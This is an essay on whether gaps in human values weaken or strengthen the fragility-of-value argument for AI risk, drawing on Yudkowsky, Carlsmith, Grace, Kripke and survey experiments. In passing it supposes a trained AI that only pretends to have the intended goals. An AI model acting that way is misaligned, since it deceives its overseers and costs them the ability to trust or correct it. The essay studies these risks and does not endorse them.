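# Does the indeterminacy of human values weaken or strengthen the fragility-of-value argument for AI risk?

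## The fragility argument and where it relies on human verdicts

People who study the long-run risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often reason about a *superintelligence*, an AI system that outperforms humans at practically every intellectual task and can use that advantage to reshape the world. According to the fragility-of-value argument, a powerful enough system of this kind, even with goals close to ours, would build a future that people would regard as almost worthless if they could see it.

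That conclusion presupposes that human values favor some futures over others, even among futures nobody has ever considered. This may be false. People acquired their values by dealing with food, family, rivals and neighbors, and those values may not favor either of two galaxies full of engineered minds. A question is *indeterminate* when no fact makes one answer right. If many questions about the far future are indeterminate, the fragility argument loses one of its premises. It is much less clear whether the danger would then be smaller or larger.

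### Yudkowsky's argument

The classic statement of the fragility argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Value is Fragile* (2009). Its central claim is that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards by which people criticize and revise their morals.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is a mind that has nearly all of human value and lacks only boredom, our dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It still values joy, beauty and affection, so it looks for the experience that contains the most of them. Once it finds that experience, it has no reason to produce any other, because it doesn't value variety. It therefore replays that one experience until the end of time, across all the space it can reach. The example depends on the mind being powerful.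 A weak creature with the same defect would only live a repetitive life, but a mind that can search all possible experiences and fill the universe with the best one would ruin the future.

He adds two more cases. One mind values the feelings that humans enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything outside it, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Another makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky concedes that he does not know whether this last mind is possible. He claims that more than one such omission is fatal, but not every one. In another post, *In Praise of Boredom*, he picks sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three components of value where losing any one would destroy most of the future's expected value, and says that we might want to be friends with aliens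 who had evolved just these three. So on his account, value is fragile in only some directions.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would have no motive to care that its repetitions were pointless. An agent that maximizes some quantity explores its options only while exploring is useful, then settles on the best one it has found and keeps using it. In his view, the human appetite for novelty for its own sake is an accident of our evolution, and most possible maximizers would lack it. He also rejects the charge that it is parochial to doubt that alien values might be as good as ours. He says he would welcome a civilization vastly unlike our own, but he denies that one would arise unguided, because the wish for a strange and wonderful future is itself a human value. Changing human morals for the better, rather than at random, requires a criterion for what counts as better, and Yudkowsky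 says that this criterion exists physically only in our brains. He does not ask in the post whether it has an answer for every case.

### Value fragility and convergence on reflection

In Yudkowsky's examples, a whole component of value is missing. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a broader idea that he thinks readers easily take away from Yudkowsky's work. The idea is that extreme optimization for a slightly wrong utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score) tends to lead to valueless or horrible places. This report uses *value fragility* to mean the claim that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values yields a future of little value by the right values. *Extreme optimization* is a search over so many options, with so much power, that the chosen option lies far from anything familiar.

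The closest thing to a formal argument for value fragility that Carlsmith has found is "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Over ordinary options, a slightly wrong utility function agrees fairly well with the true one, so an option that scores high on the wrong one is usually good. Over a vastly larger set of options, the agreement breaks down, and a maximal score on the wrong function no longer carries any information about the true one. The top-scoring option should then be about as good, by the true function, as one drawn at random, and a random arrangement of the matter in the universe is worth next to nothing. Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down.

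He illustrates the breakdown with a passage from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track and then split. Utilitarians, religious moralists and believers in strict rules all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor, because they built their theories to fit the same everyday cases. Alexander says that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism would tile the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have everyone spend their time in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, singing praise.

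The extremal Goodhart argument applies to all agents, not only machines. If two agents have slightly different values, each should expect the future that the other would build with unlimited power to be poor by its own values. Carlsmith uses humans as an example. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. The two groups share a great deal, including thinking styles and blogging communities, but at the limit classical utilitarians seek bliss everywhere and negative utilitarians seek an empty universe.

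Whether such differences would vanish if people thought longer and knew more is a separate question from whether value is fragile. The first question concerns *idealized values*, meaning what a person would value after an *idealization procedure*, which is some specified way of improving the person's information and reflection. Value fragility concerns how much value is lost under extreme optimization when two sets of values differ. All humans might converge on one set of idealized values, and an AI with slightly different values would still ruin the future by that standard. Or people's idealized values might differ a little, and they might lose very little from the difference even in an extremely optimized future. If people diverge on reflection and value is also fragile, then your neighbor's ideal future is close to worthless to you. Carlsmith calls strong convergence a convenient empirical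 hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He still does not conclude that we should fear one another as we might fear a misaligned AI, because he thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than a universe of paperclips.

### The argument in five steps

Yudkowsky did not number his premises, but the argument comes apart into five steps.

1. A superintelligence can bring about options that no human has judged.
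2. Which of those options it chooses depends on how it extrapolates the values it has.
3. Human values supply a standard by which an extrapolation is right or wrong.
4. Most extrapolations are wrong, and under extreme optimization small errors lose most of the value.
5. So an AI with nearly right values still produces a catastrophe.

*Extrapolation* here means extending values from cases that people have judged to cases that they have not. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of an introductory series on AI alignment that began in December 2025, gives an example that shows why steps 1 and 2 are hard to avoid. Suppose developers succeed in making an AI care about being helpful in exactly the sense humans intend. Helpfulness is mainly a property of actions, such as answering a question. According to the post, a superintelligence would come to rank whole histories of the universe, and the idea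 of a helpful answer does not determine which history is most helpful. The post calls the result "underdefined". It guesses that if training instilled only a messy approximation of helpfulness, the AI might fill the universe with text-like conversations that faintly resemble collaborative problem solving. Human feedback during training would have neither favored nor forbidden this, because the option would never have come up.

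Indeterminacy challenges step 3. If human values supply no standard for some region of options, an extrapolation into that region cannot be wrong, so step 4 has no error there to magnify. Most published criticism targets step 4, though some of it also depends on step 3.

### How fragile is value?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that the examples show what they are supposed to show. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she points out that leaving boredom out of a utility function sets one component to zero, and that a collapse in this case implies little about smaller errors. By the same reasoning human faces would be fragile, since a face without a nose stops looking like a face. But systems that learn to generate faces from data almost never omit the nose. A child drawing from memory does, and a person trying to write down human values from memory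 makes the same kind of mistake by leaving out boredom. She suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now that machine learning can pick up a concept from many examples. She also says that she cannot describe a slight difference in utility functions that would be catastrophic, and wonders whether it would be a slightly different concept of justice or a little more weight on satisfaction relative to joy.

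Grace's point undercuts the inference from deleted components to small errors, but it does less against extremal Goodhart. A face generator imitates typical faces, whereas the fragility argument concerns a search for the highest scorer among all possible options, and learned systems behave worse under that kind of search. When researchers freely optimize an image to activate part of an image-recognition network as strongly as possible, they tend to get noise and odd high-frequency patterns rather than an especially clear picture of the object. So how well a learned concept works on ordinary inputs is weak evidence about the option that maximizes it. Grace also allows for an exception, since training might produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goals and whose values could be arbitrarily far from ours.

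Part of the disagreement comes from treating "value is fragile" as a plain true-or-false claim, when it is better read as a claim about sensitivity. Let *U* be the right way of scoring futures and *V* a slightly wrong one. The further the future that scores highest on *V* falls short of the best available future, as measured by *U*, the more fragile value is. We can't tell how fragile value is without specifying which changes to *U* count as small. Deleting boredom from a written list of values is a short edit, but it would change a human life enormously. Similarly, two concepts that seem similar to us may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation.

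The answer also depends on what the system does with *V*. A strict maximizer takes the option that *V* ranks highest, however unfamiliar it is. A milder system might pick at random from the best one percent of familiar options, and the same flaw in *V* would then do much less harm. The range of reachable futures matters too. Some changes to the best future by *U* would lose a great deal of value, while others would lose almost none. If the reachable futures differ from the best one only in ways that lose little value, a mistake in *V* does little harm. One can therefore believe that value is fragile to errors in a hand-written goal pursued by an all-powerful maximizer, but not to errors in training a system that people can still correct.

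When the post was published, one reader made a version of this complaint in the LessWrong comments, headed *What is human morals and metamorals?*, objecting that the claim "is not even properly defined" until somebody specifies an enumeration of the possible utility functions to draw from. The word "most" in step 4 has the same problem. There are infinitely many ways to extrapolate human values, and whether most of them are wrong depends on how one weights them.

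Yudkowsky's summary in that thread compares hoping for a good future to hoping that a randomly chosen lottery ticket will win, because the space is big, the target is small and the aim is poor. The comparison works only if the aim really is poor. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts something close to a small target, namely that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable value unless people make a serious, coordinated effort to promote the best ones. It still rejects the inference that a great future is very unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers try to build them. Getting from step 4 to step 5 therefore also requires a reason to think that whoever trains the AI will aim badly.

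Another of Grace's objections concerns the standard that step 3 supplies. She argues that human values form a region rather than a point. People would probably still differ somewhat after unlimited reflection, and one person might reach different values depending on rather arbitrary features of how the reflection went. An AI whose values differed slightly from yours might then have exactly the values you would have reached by reflecting differently. If no one way of reflecting is correct, it is hard to say what the AI got wrong.

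### Where the verdicts run out

A *verdict* is a judgment that an option is good, bad, or better than another. It may be one that people have made, or one that their dispositions fix, meaning that they would make it if they considered the case. Yudkowsky's examples rely on the reader's verdicts. The reader imagines one moment repeated endlessly and recoils, and this reaction serves as evidence that something of value is missing. Even in these standard cases, picked because the answer seems obvious, the evidence is less uniform than the argument needs. Carlsmith, who admits that he moves in strange circles, reports that some of his friends endorse value systems that are content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with lives inside an experience machine, a device that supplies perfect illusions. The typical option open to a superintelligence would be much harder to picture than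 these cases.

Today's readers may also be the wrong judges. One participant in *What is human morals and metamorals?* worried that a future shaped by human morals might still horrify him, and said he would stay horrified for as long as he pleased. Another replied that his horror would probably not last long, and that a human brain is not competent to judge the entire future anyway. This reply replaces actual verdicts with idealized ones, so it helps only if reflection produces definite verdicts.

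Yudkowsky supplies a reason for doubt in a passage that Carlsmith quotes. When a belief about the world is false, reality "hits back" at the predictions that follow from it, but nothing comparable corrects a utility function. Many utility functions would survive an agent's own reflection, and they may all look the same on a limited range of test cases. Yudkowsky offers this as a reason to expect an AI's values to drift somewhere terrible once it reflects on them. Carlsmith asks which part of this reasoning fails to apply to humans, who also have conflicting impulses and also resolve them in ways that depend on small accidents.

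A verdict is *underdetermined* when the available data about humans fit several answers, whether or not one of them is right. It is *indeterminate* when no fact makes one answer right. If the verdict on some strange future is merely underdetermined, human values may still favor one answer, and an AI that guesses another has made a mistake that nobody can detect. If the verdict is indeterminate, the AI has not made a mistake. Observing human choices cannot easily separate the two cases, because in both, what people have said and done fits more than one answer.

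Human values can leave some comparisons indeterminate and still settle others. Suppose that people have a settled verdict that two futures, A and B, are each better than a universe of paperclips, but no verdict, actual or dispositional, on how A compares with B. An *admissible completion* is a full ranking of all options that agrees with every verdict humans determinately have. Here there are three, which rank A first, B first, or the two equal. Paperclips come last in all three, so they are *determinately worse* than both A and B. Neither A nor B is determinately worse than the other, because the three rankings disagree on how they compare.

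A and B can support either conclusion. Indeterminacy seems to weaken the fragility argument because an AI that builds one instead of the other has violated no standard. If most of the differences between what a nearly aligned AI and a perfectly aligned AI would choose are like the difference between A and B, the catastrophe in step 5 is largely an illusion. But indeterminacy also seems to strengthen the argument. Because no fact about humans settles the choice between A and B, an AI could learn every verdict we have and still have to choose on some other basis, such as an accident of its training. Under extreme optimization, that choice, which no human made, may determine the character of everything that follows.

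## How to tell whether humans have a verdict on an unfamiliar option

Futures A and B were easy to reason about because we stipulated that humans had no verdict. With real people, an observer sees only hesitation or conflicting answers. At least five different situations look like this, and an AI's extrapolation could be mistaken in some of them but not in others.

### Five situations that look alike

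People may have a verdict on an unfamiliar option even if nobody has elicited it. Probably no one has ever considered whether to keep a child in pain so that a monument can grow by a meter a year, yet almost everyone who heard the proposal would reject it at once. The test is to put the case to the same person in several wordings, on different days and after different questions. If the answer stays the same, the person very likely had that disposition before anyone asked, and an AI that extrapolated to the opposite answer would be wrong.

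Or the verdict may be underdetermined by the evidence. Suppose that everyone known to have valued wild forests has also enjoyed visiting them. That evidence fits both the view that forests matter in themselves and the view that they matter as places for people to enjoy. The two views have different implications for a forest on a planet that no one will ever reach. One can test for underdetermination by building two models of a person's values that fit all the recorded choices equally well, then checking whether they give different verdicts on the new option. For a strange enough option, they nearly always will. The remedy is more evidence, in this case the person's answers about the unreachable forest. If those answers would be stable, an AI that adopted the wrong model has made a mistake. If they would not be, more evidence of this kind won't help, and the person's values may themselves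 be indeterminate on the question.

People may also disagree. An evenly split poll could mean that half the population firmly favors an option and half firmly opposes it, or that every respondent answered at random. Telling these apart requires going back to the same people. If they repeat their answers, and keep them after sharing their facts and arguments with each other, they disagree. Carlsmith's classical and negative utilitarians are a plausible example. An AI could be mistaken about what any one of them wants, but it could be mistaken about what humanity wants only if there is a correct way to combine their verdicts.

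Someone can know everything relevant about two options and find that neither is better, without finding them equal. A person choosing between careers in music and surgery may be in this position. Philosophers test for it by making one option slightly better. If the two careers were exactly equal, an extra hundred dollars a year for the musician should make music the better choice, but often it doesn't. The options are *incomparable* if no positive comparison holds between them. They are *on a par*, in the philosopher Ruth Chang's term, if they do compare, but in a fourth way besides better, worse and equal. An AI could pick either career for this person without making a mistake, though which decision rule it should use is a further question. It would be wrong to conclude that music is the better choice, because it is a fact that neither is better.

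Finally, there may be no fact about how the options compare, not even the fact that neither is better. Suppose five friends merge into one mind that remembers having been each of them. Did the friendship survive? People learned to apply the word "friendship" to separate individuals, and how they use it, or would use it after long thought, may not settle this case. To test for indeterminacy, we can improve the evidence and the conditions for judging as far as possible, then check whether opposite answers still fit everything the person thinks equally well. Slightly improving one option, say by adding a hundred dollars, doesn't distinguish indeterminacy from parity, because it won't settle the comparison in either case. When options are on a par, a person can firmly reject "better", "worse" and "equal", but in an indeterminate case none of the three is clearly true or clearly false. Some philosophers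 suspect that supposed cases of parity are really indeterminate. An AI may decide an indeterminate case either way, as long as its decision fits the verdicts that people do have.

No amount of reflection can prove that people have no verdict on an option, because someone can always claim that a little more reflection would have produced one. A well-known philosophical argument seems to offer a shortcut, because it concludes that even the complete facts about a person would not determine how that person's concepts apply to new cases.

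### Kripke's argument about new cases

The philosopher Saul Kripke published the argument in 1982, in a book about Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument and the main replies. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone gives you the sum 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. To keep using the word as you always have, the sceptic says, you should answer 5.

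Kripke admits that the suggestion is wild. But if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and he can't find one. Every sum you have done fits quus as well as plus. You might reply that you learned a general rule for adding rather than a list of answers, but the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule in the same deviant way. An image in your mind or a special feeling of meaning "plus" doesn't rule out quus either. The sceptic lets you have perfect memory and access to every fact about your mind and behavior, and concludes that if you still can't find a suitable fact, there isn't one.

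Kripke has three objections to the obvious reply, which is that you meant plus because you were disposed to answer 125 if anyone had given you the sum earlier. First, dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it matches plus for every pair of numbers you could handle and diverges after that. Second, people have dispositions to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if her dispositions fix her meaning, 28 is the correct answer given what she means. Third, a disposition is a fact about what you *will* say, while what you mean by "plus" bears on what you *should* say.

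The same argument works for "good". Say that an option is *quood* if it is good and simple enough for a human to understand, or if it is too complicated for that and contains a lot of hydrogen. Every judgment of goodness that a human could make about an option they understand fits "quood" as well as "good". Futures too complicated to understand correspond to numbers too long to read, and a superintelligence would search through a great many such futures. The objection about mistakes also carries over. A clever enough presentation could persuade many people to approve of a terrible future, and if their dispositions alone determined their values, that future would be good according to those values.

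At full strength, though, the argument can't support the claim that human values are indeterminate only in particular cases, because it would equally show that no fact settles what you mean by "plus" or "paperclip". Kripke called the conclusion that all meaning vanishes "insane and intolerable", and few people would say that a calculator that displays 5 for 68 + 57 is as correct as one that displays 125. Someone who thinks that verdicts are missing for strange futures, but not for large sums, therefore has to point to some difference between "good" and "plus". The replies to Kripke are a good place to look, because a reply may show that "plus" has a determinate meaning without showing the same for "good".

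### What the replies leave indeterminate

Simon Blackburn answers the point about finite dispositions by arguing that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before anyone could get it there. In the same way, you may be disposed to give the sum of two enormous numbers even though you could never finish adding them. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass would keep its physical nature on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could add those numbers would need something like a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain you would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that does not mean you have the potential to become world champion.

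Boghossian's objection is a bigger problem for "good" than for "plus". If we enlarge the mind of someone who adds, we at least know that we want the larger mind to keep adding. But we could enlarge a person's mind in many ways so that it can take in a galaxy-sized future, and the larger minds may disagree about whether that future is good. Blackburn's reply gives no reason to trust one of them over another. Anyone who looks to idealized values for the missing verdicts faces the same problem, so on that approach every option on which the enlarged minds disagree remains indeterminate.

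Jared Warren proposes a more modest idealization. He counts only the answers a person gives in normal conditions, when she is clearheaded and not drunk or exhausted, and requires that the share of deviant answers approach zero as she does more sums. Critics reply that infinitely many functions differ from addition, and that no description of normal conditions could exclude them all without assuming that she means addition. For values, Warren's conditions would usefully discard judgments people make when tired or drunk, but they would not help with a future that a sober, rested person cannot understand. A person's moral answers also may not settle down with practice the way her sums do.

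David Lewis's solution is that some rules are more natural than others. Adding large numbers goes on in the same way as before, while "quadding" them starts something different, so plus is the more natural rule and the better candidate for what people mean. Naturalness also rules out "quood", which suddenly switches to hydrogen. It helps much less with rival values that people really hold. Some people think a future is better when it contains more total happiness, and others when the average happiness is higher. These views agree whenever the number of people is fixed, as it is in most everyday choices, but they can diverge sharply when one future has a thousand times as many people as another. Neither has an arbitrary switch, so naturalness leaves this comparison open unless people have some other verdict that bears on it. In other cases, naturalness would settle the question in a way many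 people would reject. "Only happiness matters" is simpler than "happiness, variety and truth matter", but someone who recoils from endless repetition won't accept simplicity as proof that they are wrong.

Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that you know what you mean by "plus" without working out which hypothesis about your past sums is simplest. A similar worry applies to an AI that extrapolates our values by choosing the simplest rule that fits our judgments. Its choice would be correct only if simplicity is part of what makes an extrapolation of human values correct, which is disputed.

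Kripke responds, on Wittgenstein's behalf, by giving up the search for a fact about the individual and turning to the community. We say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with ours often enough, especially in simple cases, and this is useful when we want to buy five apples from him. Other philosophers, such as Alexander Miller, hold that people become able to follow a rule through training in a shared custom, and that nothing more basic explains this. On either view, the custom of adding covers a very wide range of cases, because people who add agree on the procedure and can check one another's work. Moral customs make it a mistake to call cruelty to children good, but they don't cover five friends merging into one mind, because no community has corrected its members' judgments about such a thing. If shared practice fixes verdicts, humans have no verdict on most of the options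 that only a superintelligence could create.

Humans who have no verdict on an option today might still acquire one. George Wilson, who reads Kripke's response as a reform of our picture of meaning, suggests that what we mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time". If so, a question about merged minds could be open today and have a correct answer after people have lived with merged minds for a century. An AI that answered the question today would settle it before that practice could develop.

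Some philosophers deny that meaning needs an explanation in more basic terms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view, the fact that you mean "plus" is not a fact about dispositions or naturalness, and there may be nothing simpler to reduce it to. A defender of determinate values could say the same about "good", and claim that our values determine a verdict on every possible future even though our dispositions do not. This position is coherent, but it gives us no way to find out what the verdicts are, or whether "good" has a determinate answer in every case, as "plus" does.

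The most important difference between addition and goodness seems to be that addition has an agreed procedure that anyone can repeat on larger numbers. For goodness, people have no comparable procedure, only a stock of judgments, some principles that fit most of them, and no agreement about which should give way when they conflict. That is a better reason than Kripke's general argument to expect that people have no verdict on some unfamiliar options, and researchers can study how people behave when their judgments conflict.

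### What happens when the order of the questions changes

In the best-known experiment, which the survey researchers Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley reported in 1950, interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let communist journalists come in and report freely, and whether the Soviet Union should let American journalists do the same. When the question about communist journalists came first, 36 percent of respondents said yes to it, and 66 percent said yes to the question about Americans. When the order was reversed, support for letting communist journalists in doubled to 73 percent, and 90 percent said yes to the question about Americans.

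The effect outlasted the period. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, analyzed a version that researchers had put to a national sample of American adults between 1976 and 1980. When the question about Russian reporters came first, 100 of 174 respondents, or 57 percent, would admit them. When it came second, 130 of 170 would, or 76 percent. Support for admitting American reporters to the Soviet Union works out at 66 percent when that question came second and 83 percent when it came first. (The column headings in Smith's table are the wrong way round for his own description of the result. These figures follow his description, which also matches the 1950 pattern.)

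Smith also looked at whose answers depended on the order of the questions. Nearly all the people who would admit Russian reporters thought American reporters should be admitted too, whichever question came first. Among those who would keep Russian reporters out, 40 percent thought Americans should be admitted when the American question came first, but only 22 percent did when the Russian question came first. The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness. People who have just refused the other side's reporters feel they cannot decently demand access for their own, and people who have just demanded access for their own find it harder to refuse the other side's.

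On this explanation, many respondents held three inconsistent opinions: American reporters should be free to work abroad, communist reporters should not be free to work in America, and both sides should play by the same rules. The order of the questions determined which opinion they set aside. An admissible completion has to rank all the options, and no such ranking can agree with all three opinions. At least one of them therefore can't be a determinate verdict, but we can't tell which from the survey. Whoever chooses the order of the questions can change the answers, so a model of human values fitted to one version of the questionnaire would differ from a model fitted to the other.

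Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, tested for the evenhandedness effect, a kind of question order effect, in probability samples totaling 25,640 people from the United States and 11 other countries. The effect's strength varied with the countries' cultural characteristics. Education made no difference, which counts against the idea that only poorly informed people are vulnerable. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* describes a survey by Moore in which about 1,000 people answered pairs of questions, half of them in each order, and the answers shifted for all four pairs. But Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, found no detectable order effect when they asked 874 members of a German online panel two questions about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe.

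There are at least two ways to explain an order effect without assuming that a verdict is missing. One is that, according to *Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement*, people often have many beliefs about an issue but retrieve only a sample of them when they answer, mostly whatever comes to mind easily, and earlier questions affect what comes to mind. Someone who recalled all of those beliefs might give the same answer in either order. Their quick answer would then be a poor measurement of a verdict they do have.

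The earlier question may instead change how people interpret the later one. Smith examined a survey that asked a general question, whether people approved of abortion when a woman wants no more children, either before or after a question about abortion for serious birth defects. Among people who approved of abortion for birth defects, 69 percent also approved in the general case when the general question came first, and 56 percent did when it came second. Among people who opposed abortion for birth defects, approval in the general case fell by almost the same amount, from 19 to 6 percent. One of Smith's explanations is that, after the question about birth defects, people take the general question to exclude all special circumstances. If so, they were answering a different question and their opinions hadn't changed.

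Smith did find a hint that some respondents had no settled opinion to begin with. In another survey, people expressed less confidence in major companies if they were first asked whether they agreed with six statements about feeling powerless or left out. The effect was largest among people who agreed with exactly three of the statements. In that group, 10 percent expressed great confidence in companies when asked after the statements, compared with 33 percent when asked before them. Smith suspected that many of these people had weak attitudes and were answering more or less at random. He found little evidence that they were also less interested or less informed, and he calls his explanation plausible but unproven.

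These experiments all compare different groups of people, so they cannot show that any particular person would have answered differently. Smith recommended asking the same people both questions twice, varying the order, to see how stable each person's answers were. Other studies test individuals more directly by confronting them with the reverse of what they have just said.

### Arguing for the opposite of one's own answer

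Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, had 160 volunteers in a park rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated statements about general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The rest rated statements about issues in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight terrorism.

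When a participant turned over the first page on the clipboard, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the board, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that the state should be *forbidden* to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be *permitted* to. The experimenter then had each participant read three of their answers aloud, two of them reversed, and explain them. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter summarized the apparent opinion before the participant defended it.

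The researchers counted a reversal as noticed if the participant corrected the answer on the spot or said in the interview afterwards that something had felt wrong. Even by this generous standard, participants noticed only 47 percent of the reversals, and 69 percent of participants accepted at least one. They also missed reversals of strong opinions. The average undetected reversal moved an answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and participants missed almost a third of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than the others, but participants were more likely to notice a reversal the more strongly they agreed or disagreed with the particular statement.

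Fifty-three percent of participants then argued at least once for the opposite of their original view. Three raters judged this unanimously from transcripts of the explanations, without knowing the original answers.

Hall and colleagues hesitate to conclude that these people had no real moral attitudes on the questions. That would mean that about half the Swedish population has no articulated attitude to the most prominent moral issues of the day, and it would disqualify much other survey research. They are just as reluctant to say that the scale failed to capture people's true opinions, because the participants defended the reversed positions so convincingly. They suggest that the participants may have been flexible and open to change, which is not always a fault in someone thinking about a hard moral issue.

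Later work suggests that some of the original opinion can survive the trick. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a version with political statements in Argentina. Participants were less confident about the altered answers than about the unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration, and the manipulation didn't change how they intended to vote. It is hard to see why their confidence would drop if they had no prior attitude at all. However, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that after an unnoticed swap, people can come to like the option they had turned down more than they did before, in which case defending the choice helps to create the preference.

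Together, the experiments suggest that people form at least some of their verdicts when asked, from whatever considerations are prominent at that moment, and can defend them fluently. So a person's answer, even one given with conviction and good arguments, is weak evidence that they had a verdict beforehand. Nearly all of these experiments concern issues that were in the news or part of ordinary life, so they don't establish whether this happens more often with unfamiliar options. It plausibly does, since people have had no chance to form an opinion about those options.

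The experiments can't show that no verdict would exist on reflection. Respondents answered within minutes, and nobody explained the order effect to those in the journalist survey and then gave them a month to think. Researchers could run that experiment by giving two groups the questions in opposite orders, explaining the order effect to both, and letting them read and argue before answering again. If the groups then gave the same answers, reflection would have found or formed a common verdict that did not depend on the starting point. If their answers still differed according to the original order, that would be evidence that an accidental influence can survive even careful reflection.

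## The case that missing verdicts lower the stakes

If people would have no verdict on some strange future even after long reflection, then an AI that builds that future doesn't contradict anything they think. One could argue that the AI's choice therefore doesn't matter.

1. An extrapolation of human values is wrong only if it contradicts a human verdict.
2. On a novel option, humans have no verdict.
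3. So no extrapolation to a novel option is wrong.
4. An extrapolation does harm only by being wrong.
5. So nothing is at stake in how an AI extrapolates human values to novel options.

This argument is a reconstruction. Nobody appears to have defended all five lines in print, and the people who come closest make claims much weaker than the last line. But each premise has some plausibility.

Line 1 should appeal to moral anti-realists, who deny that there are moral facts independent of what people value, and to anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument, since he holds that the criterion for improving human morals exists only in human brains. People have an agreed procedure for extending "plus" to new cases but not for extending "good", which supports line 2. Line 4 follows because loss, in the fragility argument, is a shortfall on the right utility function. If that function gives a future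 no score, there is no shortfall for extreme optimization to enlarge.

A shorter version of the argument is that if there is no fact about what you want overall, there is no fact about whether an AI is aligned with you, and so there is no alignment problem. Someone who is sure that there is an alignment problem may reason in reverse and conclude that people must have determinate wants. Both inferences assume that misalignment depends on what you want overall. But you can lack a complete ranking of possible futures and still definitely object to someone emptying your bank account. An AI that emptied it against your wishes would be misaligned with you even if you had no views about distant galaxies.

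### Edge cases that seem to matter less

The closest published argument to this one is a remark in Carlsmith's essay on getting AIs to do philosophy the way humans do. He observes that as it becomes less clear how to extend a concept to some case, the question often feels less important too. His example is someone who values life and comes across a self-replicating cellular automaton, a pattern on a grid that copies itself by following simple rules. There may be no answer to whether the pattern is alive, in which case the person should be correspondingly less invested in the question. Or perhaps it does count as alive, but the features that make it a borderline case also mean it has less of what the person values in ordinary living things.

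The claim that borderline life has less value is a verdict rather than a missing one, and under extreme optimization it supports the fragility argument. Carlsmith recalls Yudkowsky's worry that even a paperclip maximizer would drift toward boundary cases of paperclips, which it would classify differently than we do. Suppose that an AI with the goal of filling the universe with life fills it with self-copying cellular automata, because they take the fewest resources of anything that passes its test for life. If each one has very little of what we value in life, the AI has wasted most of the universe, unless their numbers make up the difference. Whether a single automaton is alive matters little, but a universe filled with them in place of everything else is the kind of outcome that Yudkowsky warned about.

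The other idea, that we should care less if there is no answer, is more plausible, but it works only if the person's concern depends on the unclear concept. Suppose a computer program can suffer, but there is no answer to whether it is alive. Someone who cares about living things because they can suffer has no reason to care less about the program on that account, since their concern depends on its ability to suffer.

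Carlsmith applies the remark to edge cases, not to everything unfamiliar. He adds that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a fetus is a person, and life goes on. In his view such mistakes can do serious harm, but the harm is existential only if they lead us more permanently down the wrong path. This is a separate reason to expect low stakes, because it accepts that the answers are wrong and relies on people being able to correct them. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which could rebuild a galaxy based on its answer before anyone noticed the mistake.

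### The wager on convergence

Many people have a broader intuition that what we do matters a lot less if morality leaves questions open. Some of them suspect that there are no moral facts but act as if there were, because their choices would matter more in that case.

A similar wager concerns idealized values. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith asks what follows if different idealization procedures would lead the same person to different values. He tentatively suggests that this may not matter, since many things in life are vague, and there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly who counts as bald. Someone could use this answer to argue that you should defer to reflection in either case. If all good ways of reflecting would lead you to the same values, you may lose a great deal by sticking to your present opinions. If they would lead you to different values,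 all the outcomes are on the same footing, so you lose nothing by deferring.

Suppose, for illustration, that reflection converges with probability *p*, and that if it does, you lose 100 units by sticking to your opinions. The wager assumes that if reflection doesn't converge, you lose 0 whether you defer or stick to your opinions. Deferring then has the better expected result for any *p* above zero. But this depends entirely on the 0, which rests on the same thought as line 5, that there is nothing to lose where no answer is privileged.

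Zero is the right figure for someone with no convictions on the matter, but not for a campaigner who has spent thirty years trying to reduce animal suffering, has thought hard about the alternatives, and then learns that some equally careful ways of reflecting would leave her caring mainly about beautiful structures in space. Even if no way of reflecting is correct, deferring would mean giving up something she thinks worth fighting for in exchange for the rather arbitrary result of a procedure she barely understands. If that is a loss of 50 units for her, deferring is the better bet only when 100*p* is greater than 50(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above one third.

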